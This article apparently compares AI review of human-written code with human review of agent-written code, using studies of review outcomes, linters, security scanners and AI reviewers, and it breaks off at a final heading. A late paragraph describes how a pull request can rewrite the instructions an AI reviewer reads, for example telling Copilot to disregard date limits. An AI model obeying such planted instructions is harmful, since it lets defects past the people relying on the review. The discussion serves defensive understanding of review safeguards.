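# AI reviewing human-written code versus humans reviewing AI-written code

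## What are the two arrangements, and what is code review for?

Code review means examining a proposed change to a program before adding it. For decades, one programmer wrote the change and another read it. Software gradually took over some of the checking, and since 2025 AI systems have also done a good deal of the writing. Teams can now have a person write the code and software check it, or have an AI system write it and a person check it. They want to know which arrangement lets fewer mistakes reach users, and at what cost.

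### From writing to merge

Suppose an online shop wants to take 10% off every order over £100. A programmer edits her copy of the shop's code to apply the discount. She also writes tests, which are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check that the results are correct. For example, an order of £99 should cost £99, and an order of £200 should cost £180. Then she opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the project's code. It contains her description of the change and a diff, which shows the lines added and removed.

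Opening the pull request starts automatic checks. A server runs the project's tests, and other tools examine the code without running it. A colleague reads the diff and attaches comments to particular lines. He might ask what happens to customers who already get a loyalty discount. That discount is calculated in another file, so it isn't in the diff, and the tests pass because nobody thought to test that case. The programmer changes the code or explains why it is right, and once the colleague is satisfied, he approves the pull request. Someone then merges it, adding the changes to the project's main code.

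In 1976 Michael Fagan formalised the code inspection, in which a group went through code line by line in long meetings. Most organisations eventually found this too slow. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes what replaced it at Google, using logs of about 9 million changes from 2014 to 2016. The median change altered 24 lines, and the median review took under four hours. One reviewer was usually enough, and over 80% of changes needed at most one round of corrections. Developers saw the results of automatic analysis before they sent a change for review, and if a basic check on style or tests failed, they had to override it explicitly to continue. Machine checking of human code is therefore an old practice, although at Google it was done in addition to human review.

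### Who writes, who checks and who decides

In AI review of human code, a person writes the change and software checks it. The software may be a linter, which uses fixed rules to flag style faults and common mistakes; a security scanner, which searches for known kinds of vulnerability; or an AI reviewer, a language-model system that reads the change and comments on it much as a colleague would. A person, often the one who wrote the change, then decides what to do about the reports.

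In human review of AI code, a coding agent writes the change and a person checks and approves it. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes such an agent as a language model running in a loop with tools. The model takes an action, such as editing a file or running the tests, receives the result, and continues until it treats the task as complete.

People mostly have the final say in both arrangements. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests involving five AI coding tools and recorded separately who started the work and who merged it. With Cursor, Devin and Copilot, agents started at least 96% of the pull requests, but automated accounts merged fewer than 0.1%. However, the logs record which account carried out a merge, not who made the decision. A person may have set a rule months earlier that merges anything whose checks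 pass.

But this final say plays a different role in each case. When a person has written the code, at least one person has thought through what it should do before any tool checks it, and the tool's report is a second opinion. When an agent has written it, the reviewer may be the first person to think about the code, and their approval is the only human judgement it gets. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests in their sample of public projects had no human review at all. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the rate for human-written ones.

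Crossing the two kinds of author with the two kinds of reviewer gives four combinations:

| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A person writes** | Conventional peer review | AI review of human code |
| **A coding agent writes** | Human review of AI code | AI review of AI code |

All four occur in practice, some far more often than others. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) sorted 278,790 review conversations into the four by who opened the pull request and who commented first. This rule is workable, but it misses reviews that involve both people and AI, because a person may well comment after an AI. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests with at least one AI review and warn that people may have reviewed the same ones. Authorship is also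 hard to classify, because researchers recognise an agent by the traces it leaves, and a "human-written" change may contain code that a programmer generated with AI and pasted in.

Such mixtures fit more easily into the scheme in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026), which plots the author and the reviewer on separate axes, each running from fully human to fully machine, so that the four combinations are regions of a square. One of the 100 developers surveyed for the paper doubted that having AI review AI-written code would work, arguing that an AI reviewer would overlook a mistake that AI had made.

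The developer who asked the agent for the change and then looked over the result is particularly hard to place on those scales. Agarwal and colleagues found that this developer was the only human who examined 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. Agent-written code appeared to get more independent review than human-written code when they counted such developers as independent reviewers, but less when they counted them as authors checking their own work. Any figure for "human review of AI code" depends on a choice of this kind.

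### What review is for

Programmers name finding defects as the first purpose of code review, but in one study most review comments were about other things. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by content. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those dealt with small logic errors. Five of the 570 comments were about security. Improvements to code that already worked, such as clearer names or the removal of unused parts, made up 29% of the comments.

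The second most common kind of comment was a question or an answer about what the change meant. Bacchelli and Bird think the difficulty of understanding changes explains the shortage of defect reports. Programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding, and reviewers who did not know the files well commented on what they could see at a glance instead. An agent's code may be harder to understand, since there is no colleague who decided what each line was for and can explain it.

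An older study, *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009), found a similar pattern. It classified 759 defects from nine industrial and 23 student reviews. Three quarters were maintainability problems, which made the code harder to understand or modify but did not affect the software's visible behaviour. The study counted anything the review team agreed was a departure from good quality as a defect. If only things that make the program fail counted, most of these problems would be excluded. They can still slow later work, however. In one experiment the study cites, programmers worked on two systems that did the same thing, and in the less maintainable one new features took 28% longer to add and errors took 36% longer to fix.

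Other purposes concern the team more than the code. Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees used review to learn how unfamiliar parts of a system worked and to tell colleagues what was about to change. The interviewees spoke only vaguely of finding better solutions, but 17% of the surveyed programmers ranked it first among their reasons for reviewing. Managers valued having a second person who knew each part of the system. An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company had introduced review mainly to make developers write code that other developers could understand. All 44 engineers in their survey found review valuable, although only two said the comments on their latest change had uncovered a bug.

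Two sources disagree about how much of this survives when a machine takes one of the roles. In the blog post *What Is Code Review For?*, the programmer Glyph argues that review is entirely for its social purposes, such as passing on a team's habits and showing where its process is failing, and that tests, linters and scanners should catch the bugs. He concludes that review is a poor way to inspect a language model's output, because the model does not learn from a comment as a colleague would. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues instead that agents can serve every purpose on Bacchelli and Bird's list, including knowledge transfer, by producing explanations and up-to-date documentation on demand. It calls having humans review AI-written code "a dead end" because human reading speed does not grow with the volume of code.

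The point about volume is serious. The point about knowledge is weaker, since having an explanation on file doesn't mean a colleague has understood the code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes more AI in review, but warns that reviewers who receive ready-made risk reports may stop reading the code. It also cites a finding that 27.41% of open-source pull requests contain some teaching. AI reviewers did little teaching in the conversations that Zhong and colleagues collected up to November 2025. Over 95% of the AI reviewers' comments proposed improvements or reported defects, while human reviewers also asked about the author's reasons and explained the project's conventions.

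The arrangements also differ in how many people end up knowing the code. In conventional review, both the author and the reviewer have thought about the change. When AI reviews human code, only the author has, unless a colleague also reads it. When a human reviews AI code, only the reviewer has, and only if they read it carefully.

### Counting defects

Four measures are enough to compare the arrangements on defects. Take ten changes that together contain 20 defects before anyone reviews them. Their defect density is two per change (researchers also count defects per line of code). A reviewer, human or machine, files 16 reports, and 12 of them point to real defects, each a different one. The reviewer's recall is the share of the defects present that the reviewer finds, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of the reports that are real defects, here 12 out of 16, or 75%. The authors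 fix nine of the 12 and leave the other three. Eleven defects remain after the merge, and these are the escaped defects:

escaped defects = defects present × (1 − recall × share of found defects fixed) = 20 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.75) = 11

Precision does not appear in the formula, but it matters indirectly, because people who receive many false alarms stop acting on the true ones.

If a different author puts 40 defects into the same ten changes, 22 escape with the same reviewer and the same rate of fixing. The reviewer would need a recall of about 97% to bring that number back down to 11. Judging which arrangement is safer therefore requires knowing how many defects each kind of author introduces and how many reports lead to a fix, as well as each reviewer's recall. Recall is the hardest of these to measure because it requires a full list of the defects present, which a working project never has.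 Experimenters get round this by planting defects or by using ones that were discovered later.

### Why the direction might matter

The formula treats recall as a fixed property of the reviewer, but there is an old argument that it may depend on which job the person has. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered what happens to the operators of process plants and aircraft when a machine takes control and their job becomes watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong.

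Bainbridge's first concern was attention. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Her second was skill, which fades without use. Operators learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the results, so they stop learning when they only monitor it. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now, and those who controlled it manually would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. Finally, engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then give the operator what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", judging whether the system is doing that job properly.

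A person who reviews an agent's changes has the monitor's job, while a person who writes code and has software check it still controls the work directly. Bainbridge discussed the second case too, as a way for machines to limit human error. She advised designers to have the machine check the effects of an action and leave the operator free to choose how to achieve them, which is much the same as what a software test does. She also thought such help had drawbacks, citing a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

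The analogy is loose in places. A reviewer reading code can stop, run the program or come back the next morning, and Bainbridge remarked that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Many reviewers also still write code themselves. But a long queue of agent-written pull requests brings the time pressure back. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's irony to AI agents in general and cites studies that link sustained AI use to fading skills and lower vigilance. Practitioners whose writings Agarwal and colleagues analysed also argue that programmers who write less code and skim what they review will become worse reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues record this as a proposition for others to test, and some of their sources argue instead that reading agents' code makes people better at spotting subtle bugs.

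Bainbridge's argument is a hypothesis when applied to code. If it holds, people who review agents' changes should find a smaller share of the defects as a session goes on, and an even smaller share after months of writing little code themselves. Programmers who write their own code and have an AI review it should keep their skills, unless they start relying on the reviewer and check their own work less. No known study randomly assigns both the writing and the reviewing, so tests of these predictions have to examine one role at a time.

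## How do linters, security scanners and AI reviewers check a programmer's code?

Linters, security scanners and AI reviewers can find different faults because they compare code with different things. A linter uses a list of rules about the code's form. A security scanner uses a list of places where untrusted data enters a program and a list of operations where that data can do harm. An AI reviewer uses whatever it can read about what the code is supposed to do. A short function with one fault of each kind shows the difference.

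### A refund function with three faults

The online shop now wants to refund returned orders. The requirement is that a customer who returns an order up to and including the 30th day after delivery gets the full price back. A programmer writes this function in Python (the line numbers are not part of the code):

```
 1  def refund_due(request):
 2      order_id = request.GET.get("order")
 3      currency = "GBP"
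 4      sql = f"SELECT total, delivered FROM orders WHERE id = {order_id}"
 5      with connection.cursor() as cursor:
 6          cursor.execute(sql)
 7          total, delivered = cursor.fetchone()
 8      days = (date.today() - delivered).days
 9      if days < 30:
10          return total
11      return 0
```

Line 2 takes the order number from the request that the customer's browser sent. Line 4 puts that number into a database query, and lines 5 to 7 run the query and fetch the order's price and delivery date. The remaining lines calculate the refund.

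Line 3 sets a currency that the code never uses, which is harmless but may mean that the programmer forgot a step. Line 4 is dangerous because whatever the customer sends becomes part of a database command. Sending `0 OR 1=1` instead of an order number makes the query match every order instead of one, and more elaborate inputs can expose other tables. Programmers call this SQL injection, after SQL, the language of the query. Line 9 wrongly refuses a refund on the 30th day, because 30 is not less than 30, though the function gives the right answer on every other day.

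### Linters match rules against a tree

A linter first splits the code into tokens, such as names, brackets and numbers. A parser then arranges the tokens into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the code's structure. In the tree, line 3 becomes an assignment with two branches, the name `currency` and the text "GBP". The *Glossary* for ESLint, a widely used JavaScript linter, describes how each rule then receives the tree and reports a violation on any part that breaks the rule. Teams pick rules in a configuration file and can add others through plugins.

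A rule against unused variables lists the names that a function assigns and searches the tree for places that read them. In the refund function, it finds that every name is read except `currency`, so it reports line 3. The linter reports the same result every time it runs on this code.

It reports nothing about line 9, because both `days < 30` and `days <= 30` are well-formed comparisons and no general rule could determine which is right. Line 6 is a borderline case. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1* explains that a tool can search the tree for every call to `execute` that receives something other than a fixed piece of text. This search would find line 6, but it would also find a call that runs a harmless fixed query stored in a variable, because the rule checks only the shape of the call.

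Simple rules can catch serious faults. In 2014 a bug known as "goto fail" made a widely used encryption library accept invalid security certificates. Google's linter for C++ would have caught it with a rule about putting braces after an `if`, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018).

### Security scanners follow the data

To tell the harmless query from the dangerous one, a tool has to trace where its text came from. According to GitHub, its scanner CodeQL starts with the same kind of tree as a linter and uses it to build a control flow graph, which records the orders in which the program's statements can run. CodeQL also has a list of sources, where outside data enters, and a list of sinks, where such data can do damage. It reports a vulnerability when data can travel from a source to a sink.

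Ordinary data flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* gives the example `y = x + 1`. If `x` comes from an attacker, the ordinary analysis highlights `x` but not `y`. Security scanners therefore use taint tracking, which marks `x` and anything derived from it as tainted.

In the refund function, the order number on line 2 comes from a web request, a listed source, so the scanner marks it as tainted. Line 4 uses the number to build the text in `sql`, so the scanner marks `sql` as tainted too. Line 6 passes `sql` to `execute`, a listed sink. The scanner reports the whole path from line 2 to line 6, so the programmer can see why the query is dangerous. Programmers usually fix this by sending the database the command and the order number separately, as GitHub's *Database query built from user-controlled sources* recommends, so that the number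 can't become part of the command.

The lists also explain most of a scanner's mistakes. If the programmer cleans the order number with a standard function that the scanner recognises as a sanitiser, the scanner stops treating the number as tainted and raises no alarm. If the team wrote its own cleaning function, the scanner still raises the alarm until someone adds that function to its list. The scanner also misses attacks through a source or sink that is on neither list. It can lose track of tainted data in library functions whose source code is unavailable, or where the function to call is determined only at run time.

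The injection in the refund function also takes little time or computing power to find, because it starts and ends inside one function. If line 2 were in another file, the scanner would have to trace data through the whole program, which takes far more of both. In 2018 Google did not run whole-program analysis on its two billion lines of code. A year later Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, reported that analysis with deep reasoning about the code could handle programs of 100 million lines.

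None of this helps with line 9, since no list of dangerous operations includes comparing a number with 30.

### AI reviewers compare the code with its purpose

Line 9 is wrong only because it conflicts with a sentence in English, "up to and including the 30th day". A checker has to read both the sentence and the code to find the fault, and language models can do that.

An AI reviewer begins by gathering context from outside the diff, but giving the model too much text makes it perform worse. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer built for the Chinese video company Kuaishou that parses the repository and uses rules to select a slice of code around the change. The smallest slice is the diff, and the next is the function that contains it. Larger slices follow the variables that the change assigns, and the largest also includes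 the values it uses and the signatures of the functions it calls. Other reviewers let the model fetch its own context. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes one at OpenAI that can search the whole repository and run code while it reviews.

Next, the model reads the change and lists possible problems. In Anthropic's *Code Review*, several agents do this in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks the findings against what the code does and discards those that fail. The system merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. Copilot, the AI assistant of the code-hosting site GitHub, does a lighter review, which GitHub says usually takes less than 30 seconds.

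Kuaishou's system, for example, filters review comments in three stages. First, the reviewing model gives each of its own comments three scores from 1 to 7, for whether it is more than a nitpick, whether the problem is real and how serious it is. The system drops comments that score 4 or less on either of the first two. The second stage keeps only the problems that more than one reviewer raised, and the third rechecks the code and scores the remaining comments again.

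For the refund function, an AI reviewer might generate four candidate issues. Filtering may well remove the unused currency, because AI reviewers often have instructions to focus on bugs that matter in use. The SQL injection should remain, since it is a well-known pattern. The error on line 9 should too, if the reviewer can read the requirement, for example in the pull request description. If the requirement exists only in an email, `days < 30` will look reasonable to the reviewer.

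A reviewer can't judge the fourth candidate from the diff alone. Line 7 crashes if no order has the number that the customer sent. That is a real defect if customers can reach the function directly, and a false alarm if code in another file has already confirmed that the order exists.

An AI reviewer can in principle find all of these faults, which raises the question of whether the older tools are still needed. *AI-Assisted Code Review and Quality Assurance* (Saher, 2026) compared three recent models (Codex 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) with the static analyser SonarQube at detecting security vulnerabilities and "code smells", which are signs of poor design such as a function that does too much. The models did better on both tasks in accuracy, recall and F1, a score that combines recall with precision. Saher does not list precision by itself among the models' advantages, so they may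 raise more false alarms. Saher also tested only one static analyser, and other scanners trace data differently.

Saher also found that the models' answers depended on the wording of the prompt and could change from one run to the next. A team that wants to catch every unused variable is better off with a rule that works the same way every time. Anthropic suggests telling its AI reviewer not to report anything a linter already enforces, which treats the linter and the reviewer as complements.

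### Where the checkers run and what they can stop

| | Where it usually runs | Can it block a merge? |
|---|---|---|
| **Linter** | In the editor and on the build server | Yes, if the team requires a clean result |
| **Security scanner** | On the build server, for each pull request | Yes, above a severity that the team chooses |
| **AI reviewer** | In the editor or terminal, and on the pull request | Not by default, but some can approve a change |

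Under GitHub's *Code scanning merge protection*, a project can block a change from merging while a required scanner is still running or after it has raised an alert of a chosen severity. For security alerts, GitHub lists settings that range from "Critical" alone to all alerts. With strict enough settings, the linter would block the refund function because of line 3, and the scanner would block it because of line 4. Once the programmer had fixed those two lines, both tools would pass the code with the refund error still in it.

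AI reviewers mostly advise. Anthropic's reviewer posts a "neutral" result whatever it finds, even if the review crashes or times out, so it never blocks a merge by itself. A team can write a script that reads the number of important findings and blocks the merge based on that number. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes approval as "still a human call".

According to GitHub's older instructions, Copilot always left a comment and never an approval. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the number of approvals a project requires. The feature is off by default, and new commits cancel any approval Copilot has already given.

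A tool that wrongly blocks a change wastes the programmer's time, while one that wrongly approves a change may let a defect through when nobody except the author has looked at the code.

### Why programmers ignore noisy tools

Any of these checkers could find more defects by reporting on weaker evidence, but would also raise more false alarms. Companies that used static analysis on a large scale in the 2000s learned how much false alarms matter.

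*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes the company's three failed attempts to introduce FindBugs, a tool that looks for error-prone patterns in Java programs. In 2006 Google ran FindBugs every night and put the results on a dashboard, which few programmers visited because it was not part of their normal work. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 of its warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%, since many of the bugs were real but not worth fixing. Google then showed the warnings as comments during code review. Programmers lost confidence in them because of false alarms, and Google dropped the integration in 2011 when it replaced its review tool.

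Customers of Coverity, a company that sold a static analyser, tended to ignore the tool once more than about 30% of its reports were false, so the company aimed for less than 20%. Programmers also dismissed correct reports that they did not understand. For years Coverity left out its checks for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time. The checks found these errors well enough, but the company couldn't explain them to many of its customers.

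*False positives over time* (Chou, 2005), by a co-founder of the company, points out that the problem gets worse with time because programmers fix the real defects and leave the false alarms where they are. Suppose a tool makes 100 reports and 80 are right. The team fixes those 80, and 20 false alarms remain. If the next ten reports are equally accurate, the list then has 30 entries, of which 22 are false. Nearly three quarters of what the programmer sees is now wrong, even though the tool is as accurate as before. Tools can avoid this by not repeating reports that people have dismissed. AI reviewers do not always do so. GitHub warns that Copilot may repeat a comment on a second review after someone has marked it as resolved or voted it down.

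For its later systems, Google counted any report that led to no useful action as an "effective false positive", even if the report was correct. It allowed none from checks that ran when a programmer compiled the code (translated it into a form the computer can run), because such a check stops all work until the programmer deals with it. For checks that appeared during code review, it allowed up to 10% of reports to be effective false positives.

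Tricorder, the platform that showed the review checks, had a "Not useful" button beside each report. If a check's "Not useful" clicks exceeded a tenth of its "Please fix" clicks, the Tricorder team switched the check off until its author improved it. By January 2018, the platform was analysing about 50,000 changes and receiving about 250 "Not useful" clicks and more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks a day.

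Unclear wording in the warnings caused some complaints. One check reported calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, somebody mistakenly objected that the check was wrong, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and the programmers had used others. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to explain this.

Trębacz and colleagues put the trade into a formula for their AI reviewer. A finding is worth showing when this quantity is positive:

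P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose it takes five minutes to check a finding, and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another ten minutes, because it distracts the programmer and reduces trust in the tool. If the bug would take an hour to deal with later, the finding is worth showing when it is at least 21% likely to be correct. That threshold rises to 94% for a bug that would take six minutes and falls below 3% for one that would take ten hours. It therefore makes little sense to require the same confidence for every comment, and an AI reviewer needs to estimate how serious a problem is as well as whether it is real.

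Trębacz and colleagues accept some loss of recall in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass a noisy reviewer. When they use a model to check code during another model's training, they accept more false alarms in return for higher recall. No programmer has to read those reports, so false alarms do much less harm.

A stage that filters an AI reviewer's comments is itself fallible and can discard true findings along with false ones. Lu and colleagues tested their system, with and without its final validation stage, on past changes that had caused real losses at Kuaishou. With the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, validation reduced the share of useless or wrong comments (false alarms) from 88% to 75%, but the share of serious bugs found also fell, from 31% to 20%. With Qwen2, validation lost a third of the bugs found and hardly reduced false alarms. Mistral's model was the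 only one whose share of false alarms fell (from 91% to 87%) without any loss of bugs found. These models date from 2024, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to how current ones perform.

### How AI reviewers go wrong

A linter's false alarms usually come from a rule that is too broad, but an AI reviewer can give a specific, plausible account of a bug that doesn't exist. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers* (Jin and Chen, 2026) measured how often this happens by asking five models whether code met its written requirement. The code came from more than 700 small programming tasks in three public collections, each with a correct and a faulty solution. The models could not run the code. In the simplest version of the test, they answered only yes or no. In the fullest version, they also had to explain a "no" and supply a corrected program.

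The fuller instructions made the models reject more correct code, seemingly because asking for an explanation makes a model look for faults. On HumanEval, a collection of short Python tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct solutions when it only answered yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain its answer and repair the code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the test, the rate rose from 26% to 36%. The fuller instructions also helped the models catch a few more bugs. Claude accepted 2.4% of the faulty programs under the simple instructions and 0.6% under the fuller ones.

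Half the programs in this test were faulty, which makes the false rejections look less damaging than they would be in practice. If a programmer wrote 100 such functions and ten had a bug, Claude's rates under the full instructions imply that it would reject all or nearly all of those ten. It would also reject about 32 of the 90 correct ones, so only about one in four of its rejections would be right.

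Jin and Chen also sorted the models' reasons for 4,190 wrong rejections. Nearly half were claims that the logic was faulty, often with no example of an input that would fail. In another 14%, the model cited a requirement that didn't exist. In 13%, it claimed an error at a boundary, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to". Complaints about style were rare. So when an AI reviewer says that line 9 of the refund function leaves out the 30th day, the programmer can't tell from the kind of comment whether it is true, and has to check the requirement.

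When the models rightly rejected faulty code, their explanations nearly always described the symptom correctly but often named the wrong type of bug. One program was supposed to count the digits of a number but stopped its loop at 12 instead of 0. The model correctly identified that the count would be wrong but attributed the error to a missing step, when the programmer only needed to change one value.

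To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen used a filter that runs the same tests on the original program and the model's proposed correction. The filter overturns the rejection if both pass and behave alike, because the correction was unnecessary, or if only the original passes. If only the correction passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the model gets up to two more attempts. On HumanEval, the filter cut the average false rejection rate from 55% to 16%, but in most cases the models accepted slightly more faulty programs.

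Part of that gain came from the collections' own reference tests, which are close to an answer key. Working projects seldom have tests that good. If the shop had a test for a return on the 30th day, it would have exposed the error on line 9 before any AI reviewer saw the code. The study's conditions were also harsher than those of commercial reviewers, which can run code and verify their findings before posting them. Jin and Chen's error rates are better evidence of how a model judges code by reading alone than of how a full product performs.

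Without enough context, an AI reviewer misses real problems and raises false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues had people rate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. A model that saw only the diff found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. As an example of a problem that doesn't show in the diff, OpenAI describes a programmer who renames a field in the data that a service sends out. The change looks like tidying up, but other programs that use the old name will stop working. An experienced colleague may remember why the name has to stay. Access to the repository doesn't help if the other programs belong to another team or company, so somebody has to write the rule down where the AI reviewer will read it.

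Written context may also be wrong. Suppose the programmer misremembered the refund rule and described the change as "full refund for returns within less than 30 days". The description would match the code, so an AI reviewer that relied on it would have no reason to object. Human reviewers can make the same mistake, but one who works at the shop may know the actual policy. Jin and Chen always gave their models an accurate requirement, so their figures do not include such errors.

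The author can also influence the review more directly, by changing the reviewer's instructions. Copilot reads standing instructions from files in the repository, and GitHub notes that it uses the version in the branch under review so that teams can try out new instructions before merging them. A pull request can therefore change both the code and the instructions for reviewing it. A careless or malicious author could add a line telling Copilot to disregard date limits. Where Copilot's approval counts, administrators can restrict it to certain file paths. If they leave the instruction files off that list, a person has to approve any change to them.

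## How often do programmers act on what the machine reports?

A reported defect still escapes unless somebody changes the code, so the formula for escaped defects includes the share of found defects that programmers fix. Researchers have estimated something close to this share by looking at what programmers do after an AI reviewer comments, and their results range from about 1% to almost 80%. Some tools are better than others, but much of the spread comes from what each study counts as acting on a comment.

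### Four responses to one comment

Suppose an AI reviewer comments that line 9 of the refund function leaves out the 30th day, and suggests `if days <= 30` instead. The comment opens a thread where people can reply, and which they can later mark as resolved. The programmer might respond in any of these ways:

| What the programmer does | Thread resolved? | Line changed? | Suggestion adopted? | Defect gone? |
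|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the suggestion and resolves the thread | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moves the check into a new function that counts the days correctly, and resolves the thread | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resolves the thread without changing anything | Yes | No | No | No |
| Renames `days` and leaves the thread open | No | Yes | No | No |

Researchers have used versions of all three measures in the middle columns, and each differs from the last column in one row. They also rely on the comment being right. If the shop's policy were really "less than 30 days", accepting the suggestion would introduce a bug but count as a success on all three.

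A later edit can also undo a fix. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a program that should reject any quantity of zero or less. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The programmer blocks negative numbers but still lets zero through, then moves the check into a helper function that handles both cases. Later, someone edits the helper and zero gets through again. The thread may be marked "resolved" throughout, although only one version fully fixed the problem.

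### Adopted suggestions in open-source projects

Zhong and colleagues collected 278,790 conversations from 300 open-source projects. An AI reviewer commented first on a person's code in 55.4% of them, and a person did in 41.9%. People reviewed agents' code in 2.3%. AI reviewed agents' code in 0.3%, and nearly all of these were agents commenting on their own work. These shares don't describe open source in general, because the study included only projects with at least 100 AI-reviewed pull requests.

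About half of the human reviewers' comments proposed improvements to the code. Human reviewers asked what a change meant, or why the author had made it, in 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% of those on agents' code. AI reviewers asked almost no such questions. They wrote about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) for each line of human-written code under review, compared with about four for human reviewers. Around 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended after the first comment.

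Zhong and colleagues found that programmers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 code suggestions from AI and 56.5% of 25,673 from people. They included only comments that contained replacement code, which the author can accept with a click. They counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit (a saved set of changes) altered the same line and left it closer to the suggestion than to the original. The change also had to survive later commits, and the project had to merge the pull request.

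AI reviewers made so many more suggestions, however, that programmers adopted about 14,500 from AI and a similar number from people. Programmers adopted 16.7% of the defect suggestions from AI and 53.7% of those from people, or roughly 5,500 and 330 suggestions. Human reviewers probably describe most defects in words and leave the author to write the fix, so they probably caught more defects than the 330 suggests. AI reviewers also made another 27,500 defect suggestions that programmers did not adopt.

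To find out why some AI suggestions were not adopted, the researchers examined 383 of them that somebody had replied to. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of these cases, often because it would have broken the program or conflicted with how the project worked. One AI reviewer warned that a missing prefix would stop the code from compiling, but the code compiled.

In another 24.0% of cases, the programmer fixed the problem in a different way, as in the second row of the table. If that share held for all the unadopted suggestions, programmers would have acted on about 37% of the AI's suggestions instead of 17%. That estimate is probably too high, since programmers may have ignored many of the unanswered suggestions. The same correction would also raise the rate for human reviewers' suggestions.

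Adopted AI suggestions made the code slightly more complicated. Zhong and colleagues measured cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through a piece of code, which rises by one with each added `if`. Across 3,382 adopted suggestions that changed program code, those from AI raised complexity by about 0.1 on average, or one extra branch for every ten suggestions, while those from people left it almost unchanged.

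Zhong and colleagues treat this as a risk to maintainability, but it may have a more benign explanation. More than a third of the AI suggestions concerned defects, compared with 2% of the human ones, and fixing a defect often means adding a check. In the refund function, for example, handling an order number that doesn't exist would take another `if`.

### What "resolved" can hide

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates using GitHub's record of which threads people had marked as resolved. The study covered 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects. The share resolved ranged from 54.8% for OpenAI's Codex to 72.9% for Copilot.

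The "resolved" mark can mislead, because a programmer can accept a comment without resolving the thread, or resolve a thread just to clear it away. The researchers read 470 unresolved discussions and found that the programmer had accepted the comment in 114 of them, often replying "fixed" or "done". AI can also resolve threads. Anthropic's reviewer can resolve its own thread when a later run finds the issue fixed, and in the Python projects AI agents had resolved about 1,600 comments.

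When programmers did not accept a comment, the most common reason was that they had written the code that way on purpose (112 discussions). The next most common was that the comment contained a mistake (67).

The three reviewers also commented on different things. Documentation accounted for a fifth of Copilot's resolved comments and functional defects for 18%. For Codex and Cursor, functional defects made up about 88%. A programmer can accept a clearer sentence in the documentation with little thought but has to investigate a reported defect, so Copilot's higher rate doesn't show that its defect reports are more reliable.

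An earlier study at the appliance maker Beko shows how company rules can affect the figure. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) examined 4,335 pull requests from three software projects, 1,568 of them from after the company introduced a reviewer based on GPT-4. Under a later policy, programmers had to label the comments on their pull requests before they could close them. They labelled 73.8% of 1,408 AI comments "Resolved", which was supposed to mean they had carried out the suggestion. The share was 55% in one project and 90% in another.

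That is over 1,000 comments, but the researchers counted only 157 commits made after review comments, 69 of them after comments from human reviewers. One commit can address several comments, so both numbers could be right. Still, Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that programmers may have chosen "Resolved" when another label was correct.

After Beko introduced the tool, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, although it halved in one of the three projects. Extra comments take time to deal with, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from other changes at the company. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, a more recent study of 207 open-source projects, found that using AI agents was associated with faster decisions but not with better reviews.

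### Comments that lead to a change

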